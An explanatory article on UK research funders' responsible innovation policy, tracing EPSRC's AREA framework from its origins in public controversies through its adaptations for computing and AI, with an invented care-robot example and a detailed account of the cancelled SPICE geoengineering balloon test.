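# Responsible Innovation in UK Research Funding and the Expectation of Stakeholder Engagement

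## What is responsible innovation, and why did UK research funders adopt it?

Responsible innovation is an approach in which researchers and their funders consider early on what research is for and what it might do, discuss this with other people, and adjust the research accordingly. The UK's main public funder of engineering and physical science, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), made it policy in 2013. EPSRC expects the researchers it funds to think about the wider effects of their work and to engage in "dialogue with the public and other stakeholders where appropriate". Stakeholders are people and organisations that affect research or are affected by it, such as users, firms, regulators, campaign groups and the public.

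Suppose a university team wants EPSRC funding to build a sensor that monitors heart patients at home. The team has to show that the engineering is good. EPSRC also wants the team to consider who would want such monitoring and what problems it might cause, discuss these questions with people outside the laboratory, such as patients and nurses, and let the answers influence the design. The guidance in EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* allows applicants to request funding for a social scientist on the project and for the travel and meeting costs of these discussions.

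The last step, letting the answers influence the design, is the hard one. A team can mention responsible innovation in its proposal without ever speaking to a patient, or speak to many patients and still build exactly the sensor it had planned. Much of the disagreement over whether the approach works arises because some people count mentions, others count conversations, and others count changed decisions.

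### Who pays, and by what route

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that brings together the seven research councils, each covering its own group of disciplines, with Research England, which funds English universities, and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation. It was formed in 2018. When EPSRC adopted its policy, the councils were still separate bodies, and Innovate UK was called the Technology Strategy Board.

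EPSRC is the council for engineering and the physical sciences, including computing. EPSRC (2010) put its annual budget at about £800 million. Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, note that it funds both fundamental research and strategic work meant to lead to products and economic growth. This mix matters because asking how research might affect people is much easier for a heart sensor than for a theorem.

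EPSRC funds research and training in several ways. In a funding call, it invites applications on a stated theme and attaches conditions, so the call document is a natural place to ask for responsible innovation. In responsive mode, researchers propose their own topics outside any themed call. EPSRC also pays for Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs), university centres that each train yearly groups of PhD students in one field. It funded 115 CDTs in 2013/14, just as the new policy came out.

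### Where it begins and ends

The official definitions differ in emphasis. UKRI's *Responsible innovation*, a web page last updated in July 2026, gives the aims as avoiding unintended harm, lowering barriers to the "adoption and diffusion" of research, and getting the full benefit from it. EPSRC begins with innovation that is "socially desirable and undertaken in the public interest", a phrase UKRI repeats further down its page for researchers. A team focused on lowering barriers to adoption may come to see a doubtful public as one of them, whereas taking "socially desirable" seriously means accepting that people may not want the innovation at all.

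Three older duties are closely related to responsible innovation, and the heart sensor shows how they differ. For research ethics approval, a committee checks before the trial starts that the patients have given informed consent and will not face undue harm. Research integrity requires honest conduct, so the team must not invent readings or hide bad ones. Science communication means explaining the sensor to people outside the field. A team could do all of this well and still never ask whether constant monitoring at home is a good idea, or for whom. Owen and colleagues argue that the established duties are probably enough for fundamental research with no application in view, but not once researchers set out to produce innovations.

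In practice, the distinction between responsible innovation and research ethics or integrity is blurred, partly because of EPSRC's own guidance. Its advice to healthcare applicants on responsible innovation is on a page about research integrity, and the first expectation it lists is that researchers act ethically and legally. A busy applicant could understandably make the mistake of thinking that the ethics form covers responsible innovation.

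The European Commission developed its own version, "responsible research and innovation" (RRI), at about the same time, and in its early form it had much in common with the British one. The Commission's version came to centre on a list of themes, which Owen and colleagues give as gender, science education, open access, research ethics and engagement, whereas the UK framework is a way for researchers to question the purpose and direction of their own project. (Confusingly, EPSRC now uses the longer name for its own policy.)

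### The dilemma of control

The case for acting early, even when little is known, rests on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Writers on responsible innovation have relied on his description ever since. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", in the passage that Genus and Stirling reproduce in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

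At the start, nobody can say whether the sensor will catch heart attacks or mostly fill clinics with worried but healthy people. Doctors may know ten years later, but by then a health service may have closed the wards that the sensor replaced, and manufacturers will have a business to defend.

Responsible innovation involves considering the possible effects of research early, while it is still easy to change course. EPSRC tells researchers to explore these effects rather than predict them. The hope is that a wider range of people, including patients, will think of more of the possibilities.

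Genus and Stirling think the field has adopted Collingridge's problem but neglected most of his solutions. Collingridge wanted decision makers to keep several technical options open, to choose technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and to make decisions that they could later correct (he called these "corrigible"). By this reasoning, a system of many small units is safer than one with a few huge, specialised plants. These measures don't require a forecast, but they do require choices about design and investment, which a discussion of a project's possible impacts may never cover.

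They also worry about power. Critics of public engagement have found that others often make the key commitments before anyone consults the public, so people end up discussing how to carry them out. This objection applies with some force to research councils, because by the time a council publishes a themed call, somebody has already decided that the theme deserves the money.

### From mad cows to upstream engagement

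EPSRC took up Collingridge's argument three decades after he made it. During those decades, a series of public controversies considerably weakened the authority of British experts.

The worst case was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. For years the government assured people that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 it announced that the disease had probably passed to humans, in whom it causes a fatal brain disease. Lord Phillips's official inquiry found that the government had thought the risk to people was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. According to the extracts in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said that the public felt "betrayed". It did not think the government had lied, according to a summary by the Health Foundation, a British charity. This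 is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on expert risk assessment, because the officials who did the damage believed what they were saying.

The row over genetically modified (GM) crops followed in the late 1990s and was only partly about safety. A House of Lords committee then examined the relationship between science and the public. According to a seminar record held by UK Parliament, Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, later said it came about because of lost confidence over radioactive waste, BSE, GM foods and cloning.

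The committee reported in 2000 that there was "a crisis of trust", though it also found a large public appetite for popular science. When Lord Jenkin presented the report to the House (Hansard, 2001), he read out one paragraph that he considered crucial. In it, the committee wrote that people who react badly to an expert's assurance may be objecting to the way the expert has reduced the whole issue to a scientific one and left out their other concerns, rather than to science itself.

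Until then the standard remedy had been education. In 1985 the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, had published *The public understanding of science*. The assumption that people only need more expert knowledge later became known as the "deficit model". Forty years on, the Royal Society treats the Lords report as the pivotal moment in the turn towards dialogue. It also cites a recent figure of 87% for public trust in scientists who work for universities, with lower trust in those who work for industry or government. A recent survey cannot establish how people felt in 2000, but it suggests using the phrase "crisis of trust" carefully, because people can distrust official assurances without distrusting scientists.

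This shift was incomplete. The government accepted the committee's main points and almost all of its 26 recommendations, but Hansard shows that it refused separate funding to reward researchers for engaging with the public. Lord Jenkin quoted two commentators who thought the report had ended the old approach. The next speaker, Lord Winston, who chaired the parent committee, said that people's objections to science often shrink once somebody explains the issues clearly, and that scientists should do much more explaining.

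The timing of public engagement was also an issue. In 2003 the government sponsored a national debate on GM crops, "GM Nation?", when companies had already developed the crops. According to Open University teaching material, some people thought its purpose was to close the argument down. In their 2004 pamphlet *See-through science*, Wilsdon and Willis argued that engagement had to move "upstream". Singh, in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*, explains that this means holding the discussion before the technology exists, while the public can still shape it. Wilsdon and Willis also wrote that people wanted to hear about risk but had more fundamental questions about any new technology too. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, was new enough to try upstream engagement on.

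The government's main answer was Sciencewise, a programme that helps public bodies run public dialogues, in which members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it with specialists and report their views to decision makers. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the programme grew out of the Lords report and a ten-year government plan for science published in 2004, and the research councils joined in from 2005 with dialogues on subjects from stem cells to geoengineering. Sciencewise still exists and, according to Weeks (2026) in *Sciencewise*, offers match funding for up to half of a dialogue's cost and supplies an adviser.

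Weeks, who directs the programme, says its best case is a 2012 dialogue on a form of IVF that uses genetic material from three people to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator heard from more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other stakeholders. The technique became legal in 2015, and in 2025 newspapers reported, with little fuss, that eight healthy babies had been born. Weeks credits the dialogue for the calm reception. That may be right, but there is no way to test what would have happened without it. The dialogue informed a decision about regulation, and Sciencewise dialogues feed into policy, whereas responsible innovation was an attempt to bring the same kind of discussion into the research itself.

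The motives were mixed from the start. The first argument for dialogue in *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology* is that it will help the UK make better use of science to create wealth and improve the quality of life. Owen and colleagues list other hopes, including restoring trust, avoiding the next controversy, making research more democratic and getting sounder results. These aims do not all require the same action. A funder that mainly wants to avoid controversy, for example, can be satisfied if the public does not object, even if no researcher has changed anything.

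### How EPSRC got to a policy

EPSRC made its first trial in 2009, in a funding call on nanoscience for capturing and using carbon dioxide. Richard Owen, who had run a nanotechnology programme for the research councils and soon afterwards became professor of responsible innovation at Exeter, helped to design it. Applicants had to fill in a "risk register", listing the possible effects of their research on health, the environment and society, judging how serious and how uncertain each risk was, and saying who would be responsible for managing it. Peer reviewers read the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion.

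EPSRC summarised the results after a workshop in London in April 2010. Most applicants wrote about dangers to their own laboratory staff from handling nanomaterials, and they identified few effects on the environment and none on society. The call was about altering the carbon balance of the atmosphere with a novel class of materials, so it is hard to believe there was nothing more to report. The form is a likelier explanation. People who have to enter risks in a table will enter the ones they can name with some confidence, and Collingridge argued that the important risks can't be named that way early in a technology's development.

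Some applicants went further than the form required by proposing to look for new impacts as the work progressed and use what they found to decide what to do next. A few also proposed public engagement to learn whether people would accept those impacts. These teams tended to combine engineers with natural and social scientists. The workshop delegates thought the approach was heading in the right direction, but they wanted it applied to whole programmes instead of single projects, with other funders involved and more consistent peer review. They also wanted benefits considered alongside risks so that the exercise would not hold back adventurous science.

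Owen and a few other academics then argued for the idea in EPSRC's advisory group on ethical and social questions, the Societal Issues Panel (renamed the Special Interests Group in 2012), and to sympathetic staff in the strategy unit. Public dialogues on nanoscience and synthetic biology helped their case. In 2011 the chief executive, Dave Delpy, committed EPSRC to developing a full framework. Owen developed it with Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe on a grant that ran from June 2011 to February 2012, which the University of Exeter's *Responsible Innovation* puts at £54,586. While they were still writing, EPSRC asked them to test their ideas on SPICE, a contentious climate engineering project.

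The framework was meant to get researchers to examine the purposes of their work as well as its hazards. EPSRC condensed it into four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage, act. EPSRC approved the recommendations in November 2012 and published the policy almost a year later. Owen's *The UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's Commitment to a Framework* (2014) dates the policy to October 2013, while the University of Exeter gives September.

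Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. Owen is the lead author of the 2020 study, and Exeter wrote its version for a national assessment that rewards universities for showing that their research has had effects. EPSRC thanks Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe by name in the policy, so they clearly played a part. It is harder to know how far EPSRC would have gone without them. After BSE and GM crops, and while it was funding synthetic biology and climate engineering, it had its own reasons to want such a policy. EPSRC did not tell researchers how to practise responsible innovation. It still says that it "does not wish to be prescriptive", and that in some research a detailed look at these questions may be premature or even unwarranted.

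## What does the UK framework ask researchers to do?

EPSRC's four verbs summarise a framework that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013 in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. They define responsible innovation as "taking care of the future" by looking after science and innovation collectively in the present, and divide this work into four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. EPSRC's website gives each dimension a sentence or two. The original framework is more demanding, especially about who gets a say in research and what happens afterwards.

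### Questions from the public

The framework starts from questions that members of the public had raised. Macnaghten and the geographer Jason Chilvers analysed 17 UK public dialogues on science and technology and found similar concerns across quite different subjects. Stilgoe and colleagues turned these concerns into questions that scientists could ask themselves, and grouped them under the products, processes and purposes of innovation.

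Questions about products concern the results of the research, including how their risks and benefits will be distributed, what other effects they may have, and what is unknown about them or may never be known. Questions about processes concern how people do and govern the work, including who controls it, who decides what counts as a risk, and who will take responsibility if something goes wrong. Questions about purposes, which researchers probably hear least often from colleagues, concern why they are doing the research, who stands to gain, and what the alternatives are.

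Regulators and ethics committees already dealt with some of the questions about products and processes, but hardly anyone was responsible for asking about purposes. EPSRC's 2009 risk register had no place for such questions either.

The questions come from public dialogues, which public bodies tend to hold on technologies they expect to be contentious. The list therefore suits a project in synthetic biology better than one on the theory of alloys.

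### The four dimensions

Anticipation means asking "what if?" in an organised way and distinguishing between the known, likely and possible outcomes of the work. The paper's suggested techniques include horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), scenarios of several futures, and vision assessment, which examines the promises people are already making for a technology. A team risks slipping into prediction and making a single future look more settled than it is. Scientists may resist the exercise because they see it as a threat to their autonomy, and Collingridge's dilemma makes it hard to choose when to hold the discussion.

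Reflexivity means that researchers, and the institutions that employ and fund them, examine their own assumptions and recognise that other people may see the same issue differently. Scientists routinely criticise each other's methods, but Stilgoe and colleagues want them to examine the values behind their work as well, and to do so in public. They suggest placing social scientists or ethicists in laboratories, adopting codes of conduct, and agreeing moratoriums, in which researchers pause their work. The main obstacle is a customary division of moral labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and others worry about the consequences. Placing an ethicist in a laboratory could reinforce this division if the scientists conclude that ethics is now the ethicist's job.

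Inclusion means bringing new voices into the governance of research, from the wider public as well as organised interests. Techniques include lay membership of expert committees, design work with future users, and citizens' juries, in which a small group hears evidence and gives a verdict. Critics doubt whether a dozen people can legitimately speak for the public, and sponsors are often unclear about why they want a dialogue. Whoever sets the questions can rule out unwelcome answers, and confident experts can dominate hesitant lay participants. Stilgoe and colleagues still think imperfect engagement is worth having. They borrow some tests of it from the French sociologist Michel Callon and his co-authors: how early it starts, how carefully the organisers choose the group, how diverse the participants are, and how serious and sustained the discussion is.

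Responsiveness is the capacity to change the shape or direction of research in light of public values, new knowledge or changed circumstances. A project can build this in with stage gates, points where it must meet set criteria before continuing (SPICE had one). Another method is value-sensitive design, in which engineers include values such as privacy in the specification from the start. The paper's list also includes moratoriums here, since a pause can change research as well as give people time to think about it.

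Much of the rest of that list is outside any research team's control, including regulation, technical standards, intellectual property rules and the themes that funders choose to support. The obstacles are therefore largely institutional. A funder's technology roadmap or a partner's patent strategy can determine a project's direction before its researchers have consulted any stakeholders.

### From four dimensions to four verbs

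EPSRC turned anticipation into "anticipate", reflexivity into "reflect", inclusion into "engage" and responsiveness into "act". The initials gave the framework its usual name, AREA.

The shortened framework mostly keeps anticipation and reflexivity. EPSRC asks researchers to reflect on their motives and assumptions, on "areas of ignorance", and on the social transformations their work might bring. But it drops the idea that institutions should examine themselves in public, and a researcher could follow the instruction without involving anyone else.

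Inclusion changed more. The book chapter *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2013) called this dimension "deliberative", and EPSRC settled on "engage". Inclusion depends on who takes part in the decision, and deliberation depends on how well they discuss it. Engagement requires only some contact between researchers and other people, on whatever terms the researchers offer.

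EPSRC's full wording partly fixes this problem. EPSRC tells researchers to open up their visions and questions to "broader deliberation, dialogue, engagement and debate in an inclusive way", so outsiders may discuss what the research is for as well as what it produces. But the wording omits the paper's warnings about power, legitimacy and unclear motives. It also reduces inclusion, the paper's name for this dimension, to a description of how to hold the debate.

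Later summaries are even shorter. The *RRI toolkit* from RAI UK, a national research programme on responsible AI, tells researchers to "engage with relevant stakeholders". In practice, the research team will usually decide who is relevant, and it is unlikely to include people it has never thought of.

EPSRC explains "act" as using the other three activities to "influence the direction and trajectory of the research and innovation process itself". This keeps the essential point that the research is supposed to change, but drops the idea of a capacity to change. A team can respond to what it hears only if it still has money, time and technical options available, and it has to arrange this before it knows what people will say. EPSRC also leaves open how much influence is enough and whose views should count. When a slide shows only the word "act", the expectation is weaker still, because any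 action could meet it, including publishing a blog post.

EPSRC's page covers some of the institutional side of responsiveness separately from the four verbs. The council commits to making responsible innovation prominent in its own strategy and funding plans, and to alerting government to emerging issues. It also expects researchers to tell it about any concerns the process raises. But the four verbs are what most people remember, so changing course seems to be the project team's job alone.

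There is still a good case for brevity. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) draws on a workshop for scientists, social scientists and research council staff, and on interviews with people who had developed and promoted the policy. It analyses the results using an idea from Peter Galison, a historian of physics, who found that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders cooperated through a simplified common language without having to agree about everything. In the British case, the groups are applied scientists, social scientists and research funders. They can share a language like the framework's four plain verbs because an engineer can learn these quickly, unlike a term such as "second-order reflexivity".

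The drawback is vagueness. Murphy and colleagues quote Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, on how buzzwords let people communicate without "having to be too explicit about what they are saying". An engineer who writes "we will engage" may mean an open day, while the social scientist reviewing the proposal may take it to mean a citizens' jury.

### An invented example: the care robot

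In a hypothetical project, a university team has EPSRC money to build a robot for older people who live alone. The robot should fetch things, remind its owner to take medicines, and call for help after a fall. The first design has a gripping arm and a camera that streams video to a call centre.

To *anticipate*, the team asks what might happen if the robot works exactly as planned and sells well, and writes several scenarios. In one, a local council cuts the daily visits of paid carers because the robot now does some of their tasks. In another, relatives use the camera to check what a woman eats and who comes to her door. The team can do little about council budgets, but it replaces the camera with a depth sensor, which registers shapes instead of faces. It also has the robot process the data itself and send out an alert with no pictures.

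Under *Reflect*, one member asks why the proposal measures success in hours of carers' time saved. The team admits that it chose this measure because it was easy to count and the partner company liked it. It also realises that it has been treating independence as managing without other people. It adds a measure of whether users do more of the things they want to do, and reprogrammes the robot to finish the fetching and tidying before the carer arrives, so that the visit leaves time for conversation.

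*Engage.* The team asks older people, carers and relatives whether they would want such a machine and what they would want from it. Several older people say they would unplug anything that watched them all day, while the relatives want fall detection on at all times. The carers point out that a reminder is dangerous if a doctor changes the dose midweek and nobody updates the robot. A few people would rather have a handrail and a lower shelf. The team adds an off switch that the owner controls, a light that shows when the sensor is running, and a way for carers to update the medicine reminders.

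*Act.* The team can still change the design because it agreed at the start of the project not to order the arm, the machine's most expensive part, until the end of the first year. A panel that includes two older people and a carer first reviews the plan and concludes that the arm would do little more than a lower shelf would. The team drops the arm, builds a smaller machine and puts the money into more reliable fall detection.

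### How the dimensions support and obstruct each other

Suppose the same team had ordered the arm in its first month. It could have held the same meetings with the same people and reported them truthfully, but the robot would have had an arm whatever those people said. The engagement would have been real but would have failed the test of responsiveness, at least on the project's biggest decision.

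The other dimensions depend on each other in similar ways. Engineers who anticipate problems alone will mostly think of the ones that engineers usually notice, and in this example only a carer thought of the midweek change of dose. A team that has not reflected on its own aims may ask people what colour the robot should be but never whether they want one. A team that is responsive only to its commercial partner will change course often, but not in the way the framework intends. Stilgoe and colleagues therefore want institutions to commit to all four dimensions together.

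They also accept that the dimensions can conflict. Thinking about the future can create a demand for wider participation, which scientists may resist to protect their autonomy or because they have already committed to a particular line of work. The invented team met little of this resistance. In a real team, someone would have been writing a doctoral thesis about the arm and might have resisted wider participation for that reason.

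Including more people does not produce agreement either. Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, point out that pluralistic democracies usually lack a consensus on what is acceptable or desirable, and that people can misuse stakeholder engagement for their own ends. The relatives and the older people in the example both have a reasonable case about the off switch, and the four verbs don't settle whose case is better, so somebody has to decide. Jirotka and colleagues accept that every design closes off options, but add that such decisions can still leave room for diversity. An off switch does this to some extent, because an owner who wants constant monitoring need not use it.

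### The four Ps, and CARE and Act

Jirotka and colleagues wanted to adapt AREA to computing. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers at Oxford and De Montfort universities interviewed UK computer scientists, from PhD students to leading figures, along with EPSRC portfolio managers and representatives of professional bodies. Many of the scientists welcomed help in thinking about the effects of their work, but they raised difficulties that they thought were worse in computing than elsewhere.

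The team sorted these difficulties under four headings, the "four Ps". *Product* covers how hard it is to foresee the effects of software, since people can put it to almost any use. *Process* is about speed, since a program can go from release to mass use in a day. *People* refers to how many people are involved, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. *Purpose* is about what the research is for, which researchers may struggle to say because computing is now part of so many other systems.

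Some interviewees thought it inappropriate even to try to predict the social effects of computing research. Jirotka and colleagues thought this scepticism was healthy up to a point. They replied that computer scientists have produced visions and promises about the future for decades, mostly without examining them, and that these visions have already steered research away from other paths.

The project's web resource became ORBIT, which now trains researchers in responsible innovation. ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* (2018) is a grid of the four verbs against the four Ps, with questions or suggested methods in each of its 16 cells. For the care robot, a suggested method under "engage" and "product" is to let the public evaluate a prototype. Under "reflect" and "people", the team would have to consider who is in control and who will take responsibility if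 things go wrong. Stilgoe and colleagues had already listed most of these "people" questions under processes and purposes, so the fourth P adds little new content. It is still useful in practice, because a team that has to fill in a "people" column is less likely to overlook people.

The grid is weakest on "act". Most of that row covers the training and infrastructure researchers need, and only a few suggestions involve changing the project itself, such as flexible project management and "recalibrating the vision". ORBIT's more recent guide, *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers*, is much clearer. It says that AREA works only "if the research changes as a result", and that otherwise the other three verbs become an "audit trail". Teams that find a 16-cell grid daunting can use Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute's *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice cards* (2024),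 which present the same material as a colour-coded deck with one verb and one P on each card.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, instead added a step at the beginning. Leslie (2020), in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, put "consider context" before the four verbs to make "CARE and Act". Researchers should first study the norms, interests and expectations in the setting of their work, because they cannot anticipate effects in a place they do not understand.

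Contact-tracing apps, which Leslie discusses at length, are an example. An app that relies on Bluetooth to measure how close two phones are, and for how long, may count a neighbour behind a thin wall as a contact. It may also miss a brief meeting in an unventilated room, which a human contact tracer would treat as a serious exposure. A team that first learned how contact tracers work would have a good chance of noticing both problems before writing any code.

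Later versions of CARE and Act restore something EPSRC had left out. *Don't "research fast and break things"* (Leslie, 2022) expanded the "reflect" step to cover "purposes, positionality, and power", where positionality means how researchers' social position affects what they notice. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a series of workbooks for the public sector, includes an exercise on the framework.

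The "Act" step has shifted from influencing the direction of research towards documenting and checking it. In 2020 Leslie kept EPSRC's wording about influencing the direction of research and added that the results should be scientifically and ethically justifiable. By 2022 the step had become "act transparently and responsibly", and its tasks were mainly documenting where data came from, recording checks on privacy and consent, reporting results openly and assessing bias. The Alan Turing Institute's *Act transparently and responsibly*, a page of course material, likewise prioritises documentation and making systems fair, explainable and reproducible. These tasks are useful and help outsiders check the work, but a team could complete them all without changing the project's direction, so teams that follow the newer version still need EPSRC's original instruction too.

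## What happened when the approach was first applied to a planned experiment?

EPSRC first applied responsible innovation to a planned experiment in 2011, two years before it had a policy. The experiment was part of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), the project on which EPSRC had asked Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe to test their ideas. The SPICE team planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon but never did, and the people involved gave different reasons why.

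### Two bathfuls of water

SPICE studied a form of solar geoengineering (also called solar radiation management or modification), which means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The idea comes from volcanoes. Particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree for two years, and engineers might be able to copy the effect by releasing particles into the stratosphere.

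Few people like the idea of solar radiation management, and many who research it don't either. Owen (2014), in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris*, notes that it could disrupt rainfall and would do nothing about ocean acidification. Stopping it suddenly could make temperatures rise five to ten times faster than under gradual warming. Critics also fear that the prospect of cheap cooling will give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions.

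The project came out of a "sandpit", a five-day workshop in March 2010 at which researchers who had mostly never met devised proposals and competed for money. The organisers wanted it to include ethics, but Murphy and colleagues found that only two social scientists were selected, one of whom was unsure what the funders wanted from them. A senior academic who took part recalled that people discussed ethics at the start and then lost sight of it until the end, "when they realised what they'd funded".

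SPICE received £1.6 million. Matthew Watson, an Earth scientist at Bristol, led a team from four universities and an aerospace company. Most of the work was computer modelling and laboratory research on which particles to use, how to lift them and what they would do to the climate. The rest was a planned outdoor test led by Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer. His group would use a helium balloon to hold up a hose one kilometre long and pump about 150 litres of fresh water through it. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind so they could check their computer models of a system 20 times as tall. The test involved no reflective particles and could not have affected the climate.

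EPSRC followed peer reviewers' advice and withheld funding for the test until the team had passed a stage gate. Owen wrote the criteria for the gate, one of which concerned the views of the public and other stakeholders.

### What 32 people thought

To get evidence on public views, EPSRC turned to a second geoengineering project from the same sandpit, which already included public engagement specialists. These specialists kept their distance from SPICE, partly because they feared environmental groups would otherwise doubt their independence.

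In *Public Engagement on Geoengineering Research*, Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011) describe the three workshops they ran in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, with 32 participants in total. A recruitment agency invited a cross-section of local people to discuss "societal responses to climate change", without mentioning geoengineering. Each workshop lasted a day and a half. On the first day participants discussed climate change, then emissions cuts and adaptation, and then four geoengineering techniques. Their homework was to tell a friend or relative what they had learned. On the second day they heard about the balloon test, wrote their own questions and put them to Kirsty Kuo, an engineer from the SPICE team.

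The organisers never called a technique natural or described geoengineering as an emergency measure, because they thought the facilitators of an earlier dialogue had probably given participants the idea of naturalness. They also gave no cost estimates, since nobody could make a reliable one.

Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, observed a marked change between the two days, from broadly negative talk about the technology to a more mixed view of the test. This may be partly because the organisers presented the test as a limited piece of engineering research and had one of its engineers there to answer questions.

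However, the participants did not keep the two subjects entirely separate. One man in Nottingham thought it was a waste of money to build a delivery system before anyone knew whether the particles would work. When another participant said that a purely mechanical test was not a great worry, a woman replied, "Yeah but if it works they're gonna do it." One person in Cardiff did not want a say in the decision because they feared sharing the blame if something went wrong.

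Participants also attached conditions to their acceptance. The test had to be safe, and the team had to be open about it with people living nearby. Participants wanted funders to give ethics and governance as much weight as engineering when deciding what to support, and they wanted governments to be working on international rules already. Parkhill and Pidgeon warned the panel, writing "NOT" in capitals, against reading the result as unconditional support for geoengineering. With 32 participants, the panel could not estimate what proportion of the British public would have agreed, but it could learn which questions people would ask.

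### "Pass pending"

The stage-gate panel interviewed the SPICE team on 15 June 2011. Macnaghten, a sociologist, chaired the panel. The other members were Brian Wynne, also a sociologist; Duncan McLaren, who had run Friends of the Earth Scotland; Gordon McFiggans, an atmospheric scientist; and Guglielmo Aglietti, an aerospace engineer. The panel was independent of the SPICE team but not of the wider exercise, because Macnaghten was helping to write EPSRC's framework and McLaren had spoken at the sandpit and commented on the workshop materials.

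Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out the five criteria in their 2013 framework paper. The panel found that the team had met two and needed to do more on the other three. Pidgeon and colleagues explain what was missing.

| Criterion | Verdict | What the panel still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks of the test and can keep them acceptable | Met | Nothing |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met | Nothing |
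| The team explains the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More needed | A communication plan for people near the site that took account of the workshops |
| The team has described possible future uses and effects, and has a way to review them | More needed | A "living document" on the risks, ethics and social aspects of SPICE and of solar geoengineering |
| The team has ways to understand public and stakeholder views | Partly met | Engagement with stakeholders such as environmental groups, since the workshops covered only the general public |

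The two criteria that the team met are similar to those of an ordinary safety review. The other three come from the responsible innovation framework, so without it the balloon would probably have flown that autumn.

The panel called its overall verdict "pass pending", which caused trouble. One member told Murphy and colleagues the panel had agreed that failing one criterion would mean failing the whole review, which made "pass pending" more attractive than an outright fail. The panel meant that the test would pass if the team's further work was good enough. This member thought the team took this to mean that it had passed and only had paperwork to finish. On his blog the next day, Watson wrote that the stage gate "was passed, pending some further effort".

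Another member was uncomfortable because he had expected to review a geoengineering technology but instead reviewed a balloon, which would reveal nothing about whether geoengineering was feasible or acceptable. He emailed EPSRC afterwards to ask for something more meaningful to review next time.

### Fifteen days in September

On 14 September 2011 the universities and the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), one of the project's funders, announced the test at the British Science Festival in Bradford. According to the University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival*, the team expected to carry it out "in the next few months". The announcement cited both the expert panel and the public workshops, and promised further dialogue with environmental groups. The panel had asked for more on three of the five criteria and had yet to approve the test. The announcement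 did not mention that approval was pending, so readers could easily have concluded that the responsible innovation process was complete.

Opposition grew quickly. On 26 September an international coalition of campaign groups wrote to the energy and climate secretary, Chris Huhne, asking him to cancel the test. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* puts the number of organisations at 60. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group that promoted the petition, called the project "the Trojan Hose". It said the test would send the wrong signal to other countries, which had adopted a moratorium on geoengineering at a United Nations meeting the year before. Jason Blackstock, a science policy specialist, pointed out that the agreement does not use the word "moratorium" and makes an exception for small, controlled studies.

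EPSRC postponed the test on 29 September to allow more engagement with stakeholders. The delay came three days after the campaigners' letter and looked like a concession to them, but Watson denied this. In *Testbed delay* (2011), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, he wrote that the stage-gate panel had recommended the delay and that the SPICE team supported it. He later said that the decision came before the letter. The panel had asked for stakeholder engagement in June, before any petition, though *The Guardian* had published articles raising concerns about the test at the end of August. The government rejected the campaigners' request, replying that research councils, not ministers, decide which projects to fund, according to Geoengineering Politics' *UK Government Rejects Call to Suspend SPICE* (2011).

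The team then did the engagement it had missed. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports on a workshop for 15 people and 29 interviews, including 12 with environmental and humanitarian groups and 11 with scientists. Nearly everyone agreed that the test was physically safe but still contentious. One interviewee explained, "The purpose was the problem." The researchers had looked for people who would be critical but constructive, so the sample was not representative. Two of the three authors also worked on SPICE, although that makes it more striking that they reported the objections so fully.

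### Why did the team call it off?

The team cancelled the test in mid-May 2012. (Some later accounts give other dates. Pidgeon and colleagues say June, while Murphy and colleagues give 17 October, the date of an EPSRC update about the project.)

Watson gave three reasons for the decision in a personal statement, The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). No international agreement covered this kind of research, and he felt even a harmless scale model was "somewhat premature", though many of his colleagues disagreed. A patent application also created a possible conflict of interest. Finally, discussing these issues with stakeholders would take time, and the test would lose its value if the data arrived too late to improve the computer models. He said all the project partners had agreed to the decision.

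Hunt placed more emphasis on the funder's role. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, he said that EPSRC had told the team not to spend its money on the test without approval, which never came, and that "we've had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, the climate scientist who had directed the sandpit, said in the same collection of comments that the team had never cleared the stage gate and that this was enough reason to postpone.

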